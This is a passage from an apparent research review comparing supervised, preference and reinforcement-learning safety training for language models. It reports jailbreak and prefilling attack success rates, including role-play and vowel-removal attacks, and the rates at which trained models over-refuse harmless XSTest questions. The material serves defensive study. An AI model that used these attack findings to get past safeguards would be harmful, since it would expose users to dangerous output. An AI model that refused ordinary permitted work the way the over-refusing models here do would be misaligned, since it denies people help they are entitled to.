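On the Qwen3 models, SFT did best by a wide margin. On the DeepSeek distillations, GRPO was safer but refused more harmless questions, including over a quarter of them on the 8B model. DPO was reported only for Qwen3-8B, where it did worst of the three, with 31.9% harmful answers and 2.0% refusals. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests and XSTest, the error rate was 17.9% for DPO, 15.5% for GRPO and 4.5% for SFT on the model's own answers. The gap between DPO and GRPO is small but not obviously noise. When *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) repeated a DPO experiment with three random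 seeds, the loss of refusals had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.8 points. The gap to SFT is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues trace the weakness of GRPO to its habit of comparing answers within a group. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability $p$, and GRPO samples $G$ answers, the chance that the group contains both safe and unsafe answers is

$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

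Chen and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt. When the model refuses half the time, 99% of these groups contain both safe and unsafe answers for GRPO to compare. When it refuses 1% of the time, only 8% do. With a simple safe-or-unsafe reward, GRPO gets no training signal from the other groups, so training stalls on the requests where the model is least safe. In a preliminary experiment with such a reward, half of the groups were entirely unsafe. A more finely graded reward doesn't fully solve this, because GRPO then reinforces whichever answer scored best in an entirely unsafe group.

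There is a further problem if the training objective also rewards variety, as it did here through an entropy bonus with weight $\lambda_H$. When all reachable answers are unsafe and earn the same reward, only the bonus and the KL penalty, with weight $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$, still act on the model. The best policy over those answers is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}}+\lambda_H}$$

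Both weights were 1 in these experiments, so $\alpha$ is 0.5. An unsafe answer that was 100 times more likely than another becomes only 10 times more likely, and the model learns to be unsafe in more ways. The researchers observed this on difficult prompts, where the rate of unsafe answers stayed high while the answers became more varied.

Those weights are also a reason not to blame online RL in general. A strong KL penalty toward an unsafe reference model, combined with an entropy bonus, would hold back any method. The Carnegie Mellon researchers gave the KL penalty a weight of 0.001, a thousandth of the value here, and reported no entropy bonus. Their small models also started from an instruction-tuned model that already refused some requests, and went through a warm-up that kept their answers diverse, so mixed groups were probably much more common.

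Supplying safe answers helped, as expected if their absence was the problem. SFT followed by GRPO brought the average error on Qwen3-8B down to 12.5%. Chen and colleagues added an SFT loss on safe reference answers to the RL objective. In a version of their method that already dropped the least informative answers, this raised the share of safe answers to harmful prompts from 24.3% to 49.7% and cut the average error from 5.2% to 2.4%, but refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 10.2% to 14.4%. To reduce these refusals, they rewarded helpfulness on harmless prompts and used a KL penalty to keep the model close to its original behavior on those prompts. The model trained with the full method, called Beacon, refused 1.2% of the harmless XSTest questions and had an average error of 1.9%.

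They also ran GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a related attack called TAP on 300 HarmBench requests. The average ASR was 1.3% for Beacon, 6.6% for SFT on the model's own answers and 11.8% for GRPO. Oddly, all four GRPO models in the table answered a larger share of HarmBench requests harmfully even without an attack. The two tests probably differ in their requests or scoring, so only the ranking within each is informative. The ranking under attack still disagrees with the Carnegie Mellon result, since SFT did better than RL when it used the model's own answers.

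## Experiments that compare supervised and offline preference training

SFT and offline preference methods such as DPO and ORPO all learn from stored answers, so researchers can match their training data more closely than with online RL. In two fairly well-matched experiments, the preference methods made models harder to jailbreak than SFT did. In two others, where the starting model wrote poorly in the target language or strongly tended to comply, DPO did little to teach it to refuse.

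### An early comparison on a synthetic model

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, trained a transformer with about three million parameters on an artificial language, where they could define exactly which inputs were unsafe. Each input contains two operations and a string of symbols to apply them to. Whether it is unsafe depends on the combination, just as "design" is harmless with "cycle" but not with "bomb". After the model had learned to carry out all the operations, the researchers used SFT, DPO and unlearning to train copies of it to answer unsafe inputs with a "null" token, which stands for a refusal. Unlearning here means SFT on the null answer plus a term that makes the compliant answer less likely.

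They tested each copy with three simulated jailbreaks, using 1,000 inputs for each. The first combined a safe operation with an unsafe one, and the second combined safe and unsafe symbols. The third used an operation name that never appeared in safety training, similar to a harmful request in a language missing from the safety data. The table gives the percentage of output tokens that carried out the instruction, so lower is safer. The results are for the higher of two learning rates.

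| Method | No jailbreak | Mixed operations | Mixed symbols | Unfamiliar name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 51.6 | 88.1 | 100 | 100 |
| DPO | 11.8 | 31.5 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| Unlearning | 5.0 | 27.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 |

DPO and unlearning did far better than SFT on mixed operations, but no method was robust to the other two jailbreaks. The ranking on mixed operations was the same at the lower learning rate, with 92.5% for SFT, 56.1% for DPO and 51.2% for unlearning.

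The column without a jailbreak looks odd. All three models also scored above 99% for giving the null answer to unsafe inputs, so the SFT model can't have been freely complying with half of them. Most likely, the test supplied the correct earlier tokens and had the model predict only the next one. If so, the scores measure something closer to prefilling than to an ordinary jailbreak, and the advantage of DPO and unlearning is that they are better at stopping an answer that has already begun to comply.

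Jain and colleagues found that all three methods made small weight changes that acted mostly on unsafe inputs and moved their activations away from those of safe inputs. Successful jailbreaks produced activations like those of safe inputs, so the changes hardly affected them. SFT separated safe and unsafe inputs least. When the researchers scaled up its weight change after training, the model became more robust and still handled safe inputs well. SFT may therefore have learned much the same thing as DPO, but more weakly. The researchers checked the mechanism, but not the comparison between methods, on Meta's released Llama chat models.

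### SFT and ORPO on three larger models

Nguyen and colleagues compared SFT and ORPO by training three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They trained one version with plain SFT, one with SFT on answers that open with GPT-4o's reasoning about whether the request is safe, and one with ORPO. They describe all the starting checkpoints as pretrained models, but the Qwen checkpoint may already have had some further training, since they also call it a reasoning model and had to turn off its thinking mode for plain SFT and ORPO.

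They tested the models on 2,000 adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset and 420 prompts from StrongREJECT. The StrongREJECT prompts include 60 direct requests and 60 prompts for each of six jailbreaks, such as role-play and removing the vowels from the request. They used Llama Guard 3, a model that detects harmful content, to judge the answers. To measure over-refusal, they searched for refusal phrases in the answers to 250 harmless XSTest questions. All figures in the table are percentages.

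| Model | Training | WildJailbreak ASR | StrongREJECT ASR | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| | SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| | SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
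| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| | SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

ORPO beat plain SFT on every measure for all three models. The SFT models refused more harmless questions and still answered more harmful ones, so ORPO's advantage doesn't come only from refusing more often. The gap is clearest on WildJailbreak, where the 95% confidence intervals extend only about two points in each direction. Smaller gaps, such as those in Gemma's over-refusal and Qwen's StrongREJECT results, could be noise. The intervals reflect only the sampling of test prompts, not variation between runs. When the researchers ran the Gemma ORPO model twice with matched settings, it switched from refusing to complying on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

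SFT with reasoning came close to ORPO on StrongREJECT but did little better than plain SFT on WildJailbreak. Gemma trained this way was the only trained model with almost no over-refusal. After plain SFT, Llama answered 65% of the role-play prompts harmfully, while ORPO blocked nearly all StrongREJECT attacks. On Qwen, ORPO's main weakness was requests with the vowels removed, which succeeded 18.3% of the time and made up 11 of its 16 failures on StrongREJECT. The per-attack results are preliminary because each attack was tested on only 60 prompts.

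The researchers wanted to vary only the training objective, but the data differed as well. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails. ORPO needs a rejected answer for each prompt, so the researchers matched the 4,000 prompts with the original BeaverTails dataset and obtained 11,179 training examples. The ORPO model was therefore trained on nearly three times as many safety examples and apparently no ordinary instructions. SFT ran for more updates, about 470 against 260. Training an SFT model on only the chosen answers from ORPO's dataset would show how much of the gap comes from the loss and the rejected answers, and how much from the choice of prompts.

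ORPO caused less over-refusal than plain SFT, even though its dataset had no ordinary instructions. Ordinary instructions may do little to prevent over-refusal, as Xue and colleagues found with SFT.

ORPO may have reduced the models' general ability. On 200 four-option questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, Llama scored 28.5% with ORPO and 35.5% with plain SFT. Guessing would give 25%. Gemma scored 45% with ORPO and about 53% with plain SFT.

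Some of ORPO's over-refusal could also be removed with little increase in ASR. Nguyen and colleagues found a direction in each model's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests, and they shifted the activations along it to make the model refuse less. On the Gemma ORPO model, this cut refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 31.6% to 20.4%, while the ASR on 250 WildJailbreak prompts rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. On the Qwen SFT model, it cut refusals from 63.6% to 44.0% but raised the ASR from 31.2% to 39.6%.

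The researchers left out online RL because its answers and rewards change during training, which would have confounded the comparison. This is reasonable for a study of how the loss affects a model, but it means the results don't show whether PPO or GRPO would have done better than ORPO.

### Why ORPO did poorly on LLaMA-7B

These results are compatible with the ranking found by Janiak and colleagues, whose ORPO model answered half of the harmful requests in one unfamiliar test set and generalized worst of four methods. Janiak and colleagues compared ORPO with DPO, KTO and PPO, while Nguyen and colleagues compared it with SFT, so ORPO could be better than SFT and worse than the rest. ORPO also improved on the starting checkpoint in both experiments. It is unclear why it left so much more room for improvement on LLaMA-7B.

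| | LLaMA-7B | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Instruction-tuned without safety data | Described as pretrained |
| Safety examples for ORPO | 10,796 from PKU-SafeRLHF | 11,179 from BeaverTails |
| Ordinary instructions for ORPO | 9,686 | Apparently none |
| Passes over the data | 5 | 3 |
| Learning rate | $8\times10^{-6}$ | $1\times10^{-5}$ |
| Weight of the preference term | 0.5 | 0.1 |
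| Harmful test requests | Direct | Mostly jailbreaks |
| Judge | Llama-3.1-70B, comparing answers with a reference | Llama Guard 3, detecting harmful content |

Several of these differences can be ruled out as explanations. The number of safety examples and the learning rate were nearly the same. LLaMA-7B was trained with more passes over the data and a heavier preference term, which should have helped ORPO, if anything. The type of test prompt should also have had the opposite effect, since jailbreaks should be harder to resist than direct requests.

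The starting checkpoint is a weak explanation too. Before safety training, LLaMA-7B answered 91.4% of the requests in its hardest test set, but the pretrained Llama and Gemma models also gave harmful answers to most StrongREJECT prompts. At most, instruction tuning may have made LLaMA-7B more likely to comply.

The judges may explain part of the difference. Janiak and colleagues' judge compared each answer with a detailed, constructive reference, so it may have marked down vague but harmless answers. Llama Guard accepts any answer without harmful content, even a confused one. It passed 28% of the untrained Gemma model's answers on StrongREJECT. But a stricter judge can't easily explain why ORPO did so much worse than DPO, since the same judge assessed both.

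The ordinary instructions in the LLaMA-7B training data could have diluted the safety training. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* gives a rough idea of the size of this effect, because it varied only the share of general data in safety SFT. With 10% to 30% general data, its model refused all 16 harmful test requests, and with 40% to 60% it refused 14 or 15. If ORPO behaves similarly, dilution is too weak to explain a model that answers half of the requests.

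Janiak and colleagues suggest that the SFT term in ORPO's loss is the cause, but Nguyen and colleagues' experiment also included that term. Vennemeyer and colleagues provide further evidence against this explanation. They define ORPO's loss as the SFT loss plus the same comparison of answers that DPO uses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on task data, with unsafe answers among the rejected ones. On grade-school mathematics, the average ASR was 6.8% for ORPO, 8.5% for SFT and 9.1% for DPO. On their other three datasets, the three methods differed by no more than about a point. Adding the SFT term therefore did not make the model less safe than DPO alone, although this experiment measured how safety changed during task training rather than how well the model learned to refuse.

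The most plausible remaining explanation is that the models differ. LLaMA-7B was pretrained on 1 trillion tokens, compared with about 15 trillion for the Llama 3.1 family, and the newer models may generalize better from the same number of refusals. To test this, researchers would need to train an old and a new model with each of ORPO and DPO, using the same pairs, and evaluate the results with the same judge.

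### When DPO taught little about refusing

In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) compared SFT with SFT followed by DPO in Hausa, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria and Niger. They machine-translated 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, and people corrected 3,000 of the translations. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers trained one SFT model on the corrected examples and another on all 10,000, then applied DPO to each. Google's Gemini judged the answers to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. The quality score runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether an answer to a harmful prompt is in clear, appropriate Hausa.

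| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Quality on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 40.5% | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.235 | 0.036 |

All five models had a perfect refusal rate on the harmful prompts, including the one without safety training. This is weak evidence of safety, because the judge counted any harmless answer as a refusal. For example, when a prompt asked how to steal candles from a shop, the model without safety training wrote muddled sentences about the shop, and the judge counted them as a refusal.

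Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model to refuse fluently and DPO teaches it when to refuse. They attribute the drop in quality to the DPO loss, which rewards a preference between two answers but does not directly reward good Hausa. Judging by the numbers, however, DPO seems simply to have returned the models almost exactly to where they started. In the sample answers, the DPO models gave nearly the same muddled replies as the untrained model, and all three answered a question about a Hausa food in Chinese. This is surprising because DPO normally keeps a model close to its reference, which here should be the SFT model. DPO may have undone the SFT, or the DPO runs may not have started from the SFT weights. Either way, the drop in false refusals is poor evidence that DPO taught the models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

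The data also limited what DPO could learn. Each of the 7,000 uncorrected pairs contained two safe answers of different quality, so the model couldn't learn from them to prefer refusing over complying. Adding these pairs clearly helped SFT, which learns directly from the chosen answer, but hardly changed the DPO results.

The three DPO attempts in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* failed in a different way. The developers ran the first two on an earlier generation of their Brazilian-Portuguese model, which has 1.72 billion parameters. The first used harmful examples from an existing dataset and brought no improvement. For the second, they paired good refusals with the model's own harmful answers. A 24-step run had almost no effect. A 153-step run reached nearly 100% training accuracy, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The third, on the newer model, used about 28,400 pairs from other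 developers, along with a second dataset, and also failed.

The training metrics of the longer run show how this can happen. The reward for the chosen answers rose by 0.85. With $\beta = 0.1$, this means that their log-probability rose by 8.5, which makes a refusal about 4,900 times likelier. (So this was not likelihood displacement, where the chosen answer itself becomes less likely.) That sounds like a lot, but the gain covers the whole answer. If a refusal has 50 tokens and the gain is spread evenly, each token becomes only about 19% likelier:

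$$e^{8.5/50} = e^{0.17} \approx 1.19$$

A model that opened with a refusal 1% of the time would then do so about 1.2% of the time. Training accuracy would still be perfect, because it only measures whether the refusal has gained more than the harmful answer.

SFT then succeeded on the newer model, which had refused only about 1% to 3% of harmful requests. The developers trained it on 1,539 refusals, 280 examples of helping with harmless requests and 1,700 general examples. The final model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests (95% confidence interval: 94.1% to 98.7%). The developers read the six answers that their automatic check had not counted as refusals and found only one case of harmful compliance. The model also refused 9.2% of 184 harmless requests.

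Reaching that result took several rounds of adjusting the data. An earlier version trained with only 10.6% general data refused all 16 harmful test requests, but also half of the 34 harmless ones. In the experiment that varied only the share of general data, over-refusal fell from 32.4% with 10% general data to 5.9% with 50%. It rose to 11.8% with 60%, but that is a difference of two requests in 34, which could easily be chance.

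The comparison put DPO at a disadvantage. The longer DPO run used a learning rate of $1\times10^{-6}$ and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights that usually needs a higher rate. The developers also never ran DPO on the prompts and refusals that worked for SFT, so their results don't show that better-tuned DPO would have failed on this model.

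## Prefilling tests and what the DPO loss teaches

Prefilling is a harder test than a direct request because safety training often changes little beyond the first few tokens of an answer. In the closest comparison of DPO and SFT, DPO resisted prefilling less well. Both the loss and the training data seem to matter, and the data may matter more.

### DPO and SFT on two chat models

In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-It, two chat models that already had safety training, on 400 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI. For each request, the original chat model wrote a refusal, and a copy fine-tuned to comply wrote a harmful answer. The researchers checked the pairs by hand and added 400 ordinary instructions to preserve the models' general abilities.

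Like Qi and colleagues, they built recovery examples, in which a refusal follows the opening of a harmful answer. The length of the opening varied at random.

The paper's own method, DOOR, combines the SFT loss on these refusals with a loss that lowers the probability of the harmful answer relative to a reference model. A second version, W-DOOR, gives extra weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "cannot". It identifies them as the tokens to which a DPO-trained model assigns much higher probability than the reference model does.

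For the prefilling test, the researchers prefilled between 3 and 25 tokens of a harmful answer to SORRY-Bench requests held out of training. They also ran GCG, AutoDAN and a multi-turn attack that works up to the harmful request. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent. The SFT models were trained on recovery examples.

| Model | Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
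|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 54.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 52.1 |
| | SFT | 7.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.1 |
| | DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 52.1 |
| | DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 48.9 |
| | W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 34.6 | 19.0 | 9.8 | 55.4 |
| | SFT | 1.0 | 15.6 | 2.0 | 50.5 |
| | DPO | 6.0 | 14.8 | 4.8 | 44.6 |
| | DOOR | 0.9 | 10.6 | 1.5 | 52.5 |
| | W-DOOR | 0.5 | 10.3 | 2.0 | 34.7 |

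DPO cut the prefilling ASR by more than half on both models, but it was still three times as high as with SFT on Llama and six times as high on Gemma. DOOR was only slightly better than SFT.

Under the other attacks, DPO was not clearly worse than SFT. It did slightly better under GCG on both models, and better under the multi-turn attack on Gemma. Zhao and colleagues consider the prefilling ASR a reliable measure of general robustness, but these results don't fit that view well, and neither do those of a Llama model that other developers trained with a defense called representation rerouting. Its ASR was 4.5% under GCG and 0% under AutoDAN, but 33.8% under prefilling. The GCG and AutoDAN results come from an easier test, because the researchers optimized those attacks against the original models and reused them on the trained ones.

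The settings may have put DPO at a disadvantage. Every method trained for ten passes over the data at a learning rate of $1\times10^{-5}$, ten times the rate Janiak and colleagues used for their successful DPO model. On Gemma, DPO lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 53.6% to 47.8%, while SFT lowered it to 51.3%. Most of the gain in robustness came in the first pass, and further training damaged general ability more with DPO than with SFT. DPO might have done better with fewer passes or a lower learning rate.

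DPO also refused more XSTest questions than SFT, by 6 percentage points on Llama and 4 on Gemma. The absolute rates are hard to interpret, since even the original models refused over 40%. The researchers describe the test as 350 safe questions, but XSTest contains only 250 safe ones, so some of the questions may have been harmful ones that a model should refuse.

### Separating the loss from the recovery examples

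Because the SFT models had recovery examples, their lead over DPO could have come from the data rather than the loss. To check, Zhao and colleagues used each method to train models with and without these examples. For every method, the models trained with recovery examples resisted prefilling much better. Those trained without them tended to become more vulnerable as the prefilled text got longer. DPO gained less from the examples than SFT did, so the loss seems to affect how much a model learns from them.

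The two losses cover different situations. Plain SFT on refusals trains the model only on text that follows a request or the start of a refusal, and never on what to write after a harmful opening. DPO does reach that point, because the probability of the rejected answer is a product over its tokens:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x, y_{l,<t})$$

Lowering this sum makes each harmful token less likely after the harmful tokens before it, but the loss doesn't specify what the model should write there instead. SFT on recovery examples directly trains the model to write a refusal at that point.

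This could explain why Jain and colleagues found the opposite ranking on their synthetic model. In that model, DPO was far better than SFT at stopping an answer that had apparently begun to comply, but their SFT data had no recovery examples. The ranking of SFT and DPO under prefilling may therefore depend on whether the SFT data include such examples.

Recovery examples also avoid the gradient problem described by Lyu and colleagues, where training has little effect at positions the model already predicts with near certainty. A refusal is an unlikely continuation of a harmful opening, so its tokens have a high loss and produce large gradients. This fits Zhao and colleagues' measurements, in which SFT with recovery examples changed the model's predictions fairly evenly across the answer, while DPO changed mainly the first few tokens.

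A model that recovers from a harmful opening may still be vulnerable later in its answer. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage into the middle of a refusal and found that it could make the rest of the answer harmful, even after many tokens of refusing. They then trained models to return to the refusal, choosing the most damaging of several random insertions each time. This improved resistance to the attack and kept the models competitive under ordinary prefilling.

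SFT data can also improve resistance to prefilling in other ways. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) compared ordinary SFT with a variant meant to make the model internalize a safe role. Prefilling raised the ASR much less with the variant on most models. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) prefilled Mistral, Alpaca and Vicuna models with a fixed compliant opening. Its training method, NEST, led to less harmful answers than DPO on all three, but this comparison doesn't show how DPO would rank against SFT.

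### What the DPO gradient does

Zhao and colleagues trace the weakness of DPO to its gradient. For one pair of answers, let $m = \rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)$ be the gap in the DPO loss, which measures how much the refusal $y_w$ has gained on the harmful answer $y_l$ since training began. A training step moves the weights in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\, c\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big], \qquad c = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta m}}$$

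The first term in the brackets pushes the refusal up, and the second pushes the harmful answer down. Both have the same weight, $c$.

To see what this does to the model's output, Zhao and colleagues treat each answer as a single choice with a raw score $s$. The log-probability of an answer is its score minus a normalizing term that is the same for every answer. That term cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

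$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\, c\,\big[\nabla_\theta s_{y_w} - \nabla_\theta s_{y_l}\big]$$

So DPO raises one score and lowers another, and puts no direct pressure on any other answer the model might give.

The weight $c$ starts at 0.5, when the gap is zero. As the gap grows, $c$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-\beta m}$. Zhao and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.5, so a gap of 10 brings $c$ down to 0.0067, about one seventy-fifth of its initial value, and learning from the pair nearly stops.

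In the same single-choice picture, SFT's push on the refusal's score is proportional to $1-\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, so it fades only when the refusal has become likely in absolute terms. The DPO push fades once the refusal's probability has risen enough relative to the harmful answer's, even if the refusal is still unlikely.

This matters for prefilling because the gap is measured over whole answers. Suppose training makes the first token of the harmful answer about 22,000 times less likely and changes nothing else. The gap is then 10, and further training does almost nothing to make the later harmful tokens less likely, although each is still as likely as before once the first is in place. An attacker who prefills the first token bypasses the only part that changed. Real training is less extreme, but DPO's changes are concentrated in the first few tokens, which suggests that something similar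 happens.

The gap can also grow while the refusal becomes less likely. Take $\beta = 0.1$, and suppose that the log-probability of the refusal falls by 1 relative to the reference model and that of the harmful answer falls by 5. The gap is $-1-(-5) = 4$, and the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(0.1\times 4) = \log\big(1+e^{-0.4}\big) \approx 0.513$$

The loss started at 0.693, so by this measure training has made progress. But the refusal is now 37% as likely as before. If the refusal started at 30% and the harmful answer at 10%, they are now at about 11% and below 0.1%. The roughly 29 percentage points they lost must go to answers outside the pair. These could be other refusals, which would be harmless, or other ways of complying, and the loss is the same in either case. The weight $c$ is still 0.40, so training would continue in much the same way.

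DPO training can make a refusal less likely, even though the gradient favors raising its score and lowering the harmful answer's, because all the scores depend on the same weights. If the model could adjust each score separately, those two changes would always make the refusal likelier. With shared weights, a change that lowers the harmful answer's score can also lower the score of a refusal that resembles it, or raise a third answer's. Zhao and colleagues found signs of this in their own models. After a harmful opening, their DPO model gave the refusal's tokens a lower probability than the original model did.

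### When DPO makes refusals rarer

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied what they call likelihood displacement, in which the DPO loss falls but the chosen answers become less likely on average. They call it benign if the probability goes to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

"Unintentional Unalignment" first shows DPO lowering the probability of the preferred answer in a very simple case, with a single training prompt and one-word answers. When the small model OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at worst, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes".

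A toy example shows how "Yes" can gain when it appears in neither answer. A language model scores each word by comparing a vector for that word with a vector for the current context. Imagine that word vectors have only two coordinates, one for negation and one for plainness:

| Word | Vector | Change in score after one step |
|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 0.5) | −0.25 |
| Never | (1.5, 0) | −0.75 |
| Yes | (−1, 0.5) | +0.75 |

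DPO moves the context vector toward "No" minus "Never", which is (−0.5, 0.5). If the word vectors stay fixed, each word's score changes by the dot product of its vector with this direction. "No" gains on "Never", so the loss falls. But the two words share most of their negation, so the subtraction cancels it and leaves a direction that points toward "Yes".

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $h^w_k$ and $h^l_k$ are the model's internal vectors at each position of the chosen and rejected answers, it is

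$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^w_k,\ \sum_k h^l_k \Big\rangle - \Big\|\sum_k h^w_k\Big\|^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. When the researchers trained on groups of 512 pairs, the chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict this drop in probability.

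They then tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more often. For each harmful request in SORRY-Bench, they sampled two answers from the model itself and had a judge label each as a refusal or non-refusal. They ranked refusals above non-refusals and used a general reward model to rank answers with the same label. Since both models already refused most requests, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

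After one pass of DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, the refusal rate on the training requests dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It dropped by similar amounts on new requests. These drops are surprising because the researchers trained only on harmful requests, with no helpfulness data that could have made the models more likely to comply.

The refusal rate also fell when the researchers trained only on pairs of two harmful answers, so pairs of two refusals were not the only cause. In both kinds of pair, the two answers resemble each other.

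Razin and colleagues' main remedy is to remove such pairs. When they kept only the 5% with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made the refusal rate drop again. Adding an SFT term on the chosen answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less than filtering did. Pairing refusals with harmful answers, using human-labeled responses from various models, avoided displacement too, although that run used a learning rate only a fifth as high.

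The filtered dataset held 5% of the training pairs. SORRY-Bench has 450 requests, so that is only about 18 pairs, fewer than one batch of 32. Such a short run is unlikely to do much damage, but that alone wouldn't explain why refusals became more common.

These results qualify the idea that preference training works better on the model's own answers. Xu and colleagues improved DPO's safety by repeating it with fresh answers from the model, but a model that mostly refuses provides little contrast between answers. GRPO with a simple safe-or-unsafe reward learns nothing from a group of refusals, but DPO with a tie-breaking reward model still learns from a pair of them, and what it learns can be harmful. Displacement is also one possible reason unsafe answers rose after the DPO stage of OLMo 3, a family of open models.

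Training on pairs of clearly different responses may protect ordinary refusals without teaching the model to recover once it has begun a harmful answer. Zhao and colleagues paired refusals with harmful answers, much as in Razin and colleagues' third remedy, but their DPO model still became less likely to refuse after a harmful opening.

### Prefilling after online RL

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have given one model matched safety training by SFT, DPO and online RL and then tested all three versions with prefilling. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* includes such models, but prefilling is not among the four attacks in its main evaluation.

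The closest match to this comparison is *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026), which applied SFT, DPO and GRPO to nine open chat models. It trained them to recognize, when asked afterwards, that they had not intended a prefilled answer. The training improved this recognition but raised the attack success rate under prefilling on most models, so a model that can disown a harmful answer afterwards evidently can't necessarily stop one. Because the training was not designed to teach refusal, the experiment can't show which method teaches it best.

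In theory, online RL should have trouble with prefilling, because harmful openings become too rare for the reward to act on what follows them, as Qi and colleagues argue. A small calculation shows how weak the training signal gets. Suppose a model begins harmfully with probability $p$, and then carries on to a harmful answer with probability $q$. If every other opening leads to a safe answer, and safe answers earn 1 and harmful ones 0, the average reward is

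$$\mathbb{E}[r] = 1 - pq$$

Reducing $q$ raises the average reward by only $p$ times the reduction. If $p$ is 0.001 and $q$ is 0.9, the model answers 0.09% of requests harmfully, so learning to recover every time would raise the average reward by 0.0009. With eight samples per prompt, the chance that at least one contains a harmful opening is 0.8%. An attacker who prefills the opening sets $p$ to 1, and the model then answers harmfully 90% of the time.

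This can happen even though the reward gives full credit to an answer that starts harmfully and ends in a refusal, because the model rarely writes one. How much the model learns to recover should therefore depend on how often it starts answers harmfully during training. If the initial model often does this, RL can reinforce its successful recoveries until harmful openings become rare.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, tested SFT and online RL under prefilling, but not DPO. They trained two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful and 3,000 mathematics problems. The RL algorithm was DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They then prefilled the model's reasoning, rather than its answer, with unsafe reasoning from a weaker model. The table shows the percentage of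 safe final answers to StrongREJECT requests, averaged over three runs.

| Training | 8B, no prefilling | 8B, prefilled | 14B, no prefilling | 14B, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 45.1 | 68.7 | 49.2 |
| SFT | 73.5 | 57.5 | 85.4 | 59.1 |
| Online RL | 96.8 | 79.2 | 99.0 | 80.5 |
| Online RL with prefilled training | 99.7 | 98.7 | 99.0 | 98.1 |

Ordinary online RL was much safer than SFT under prefilling, even though neither method trained on prefilled text. Prefilling still reduced its safety by about 18 points on each model, compared with 16 and 26 points for SFT. Without prefilling, the starting models gave unsafe answers to 42% (8B) and 31% (14B) of the requests, so RL probably sampled many flawed lines of reasoning early in training, including some that recovered and could be reinforced. It would sample fewer of these recoveries from a model that already refuses almost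 everything.

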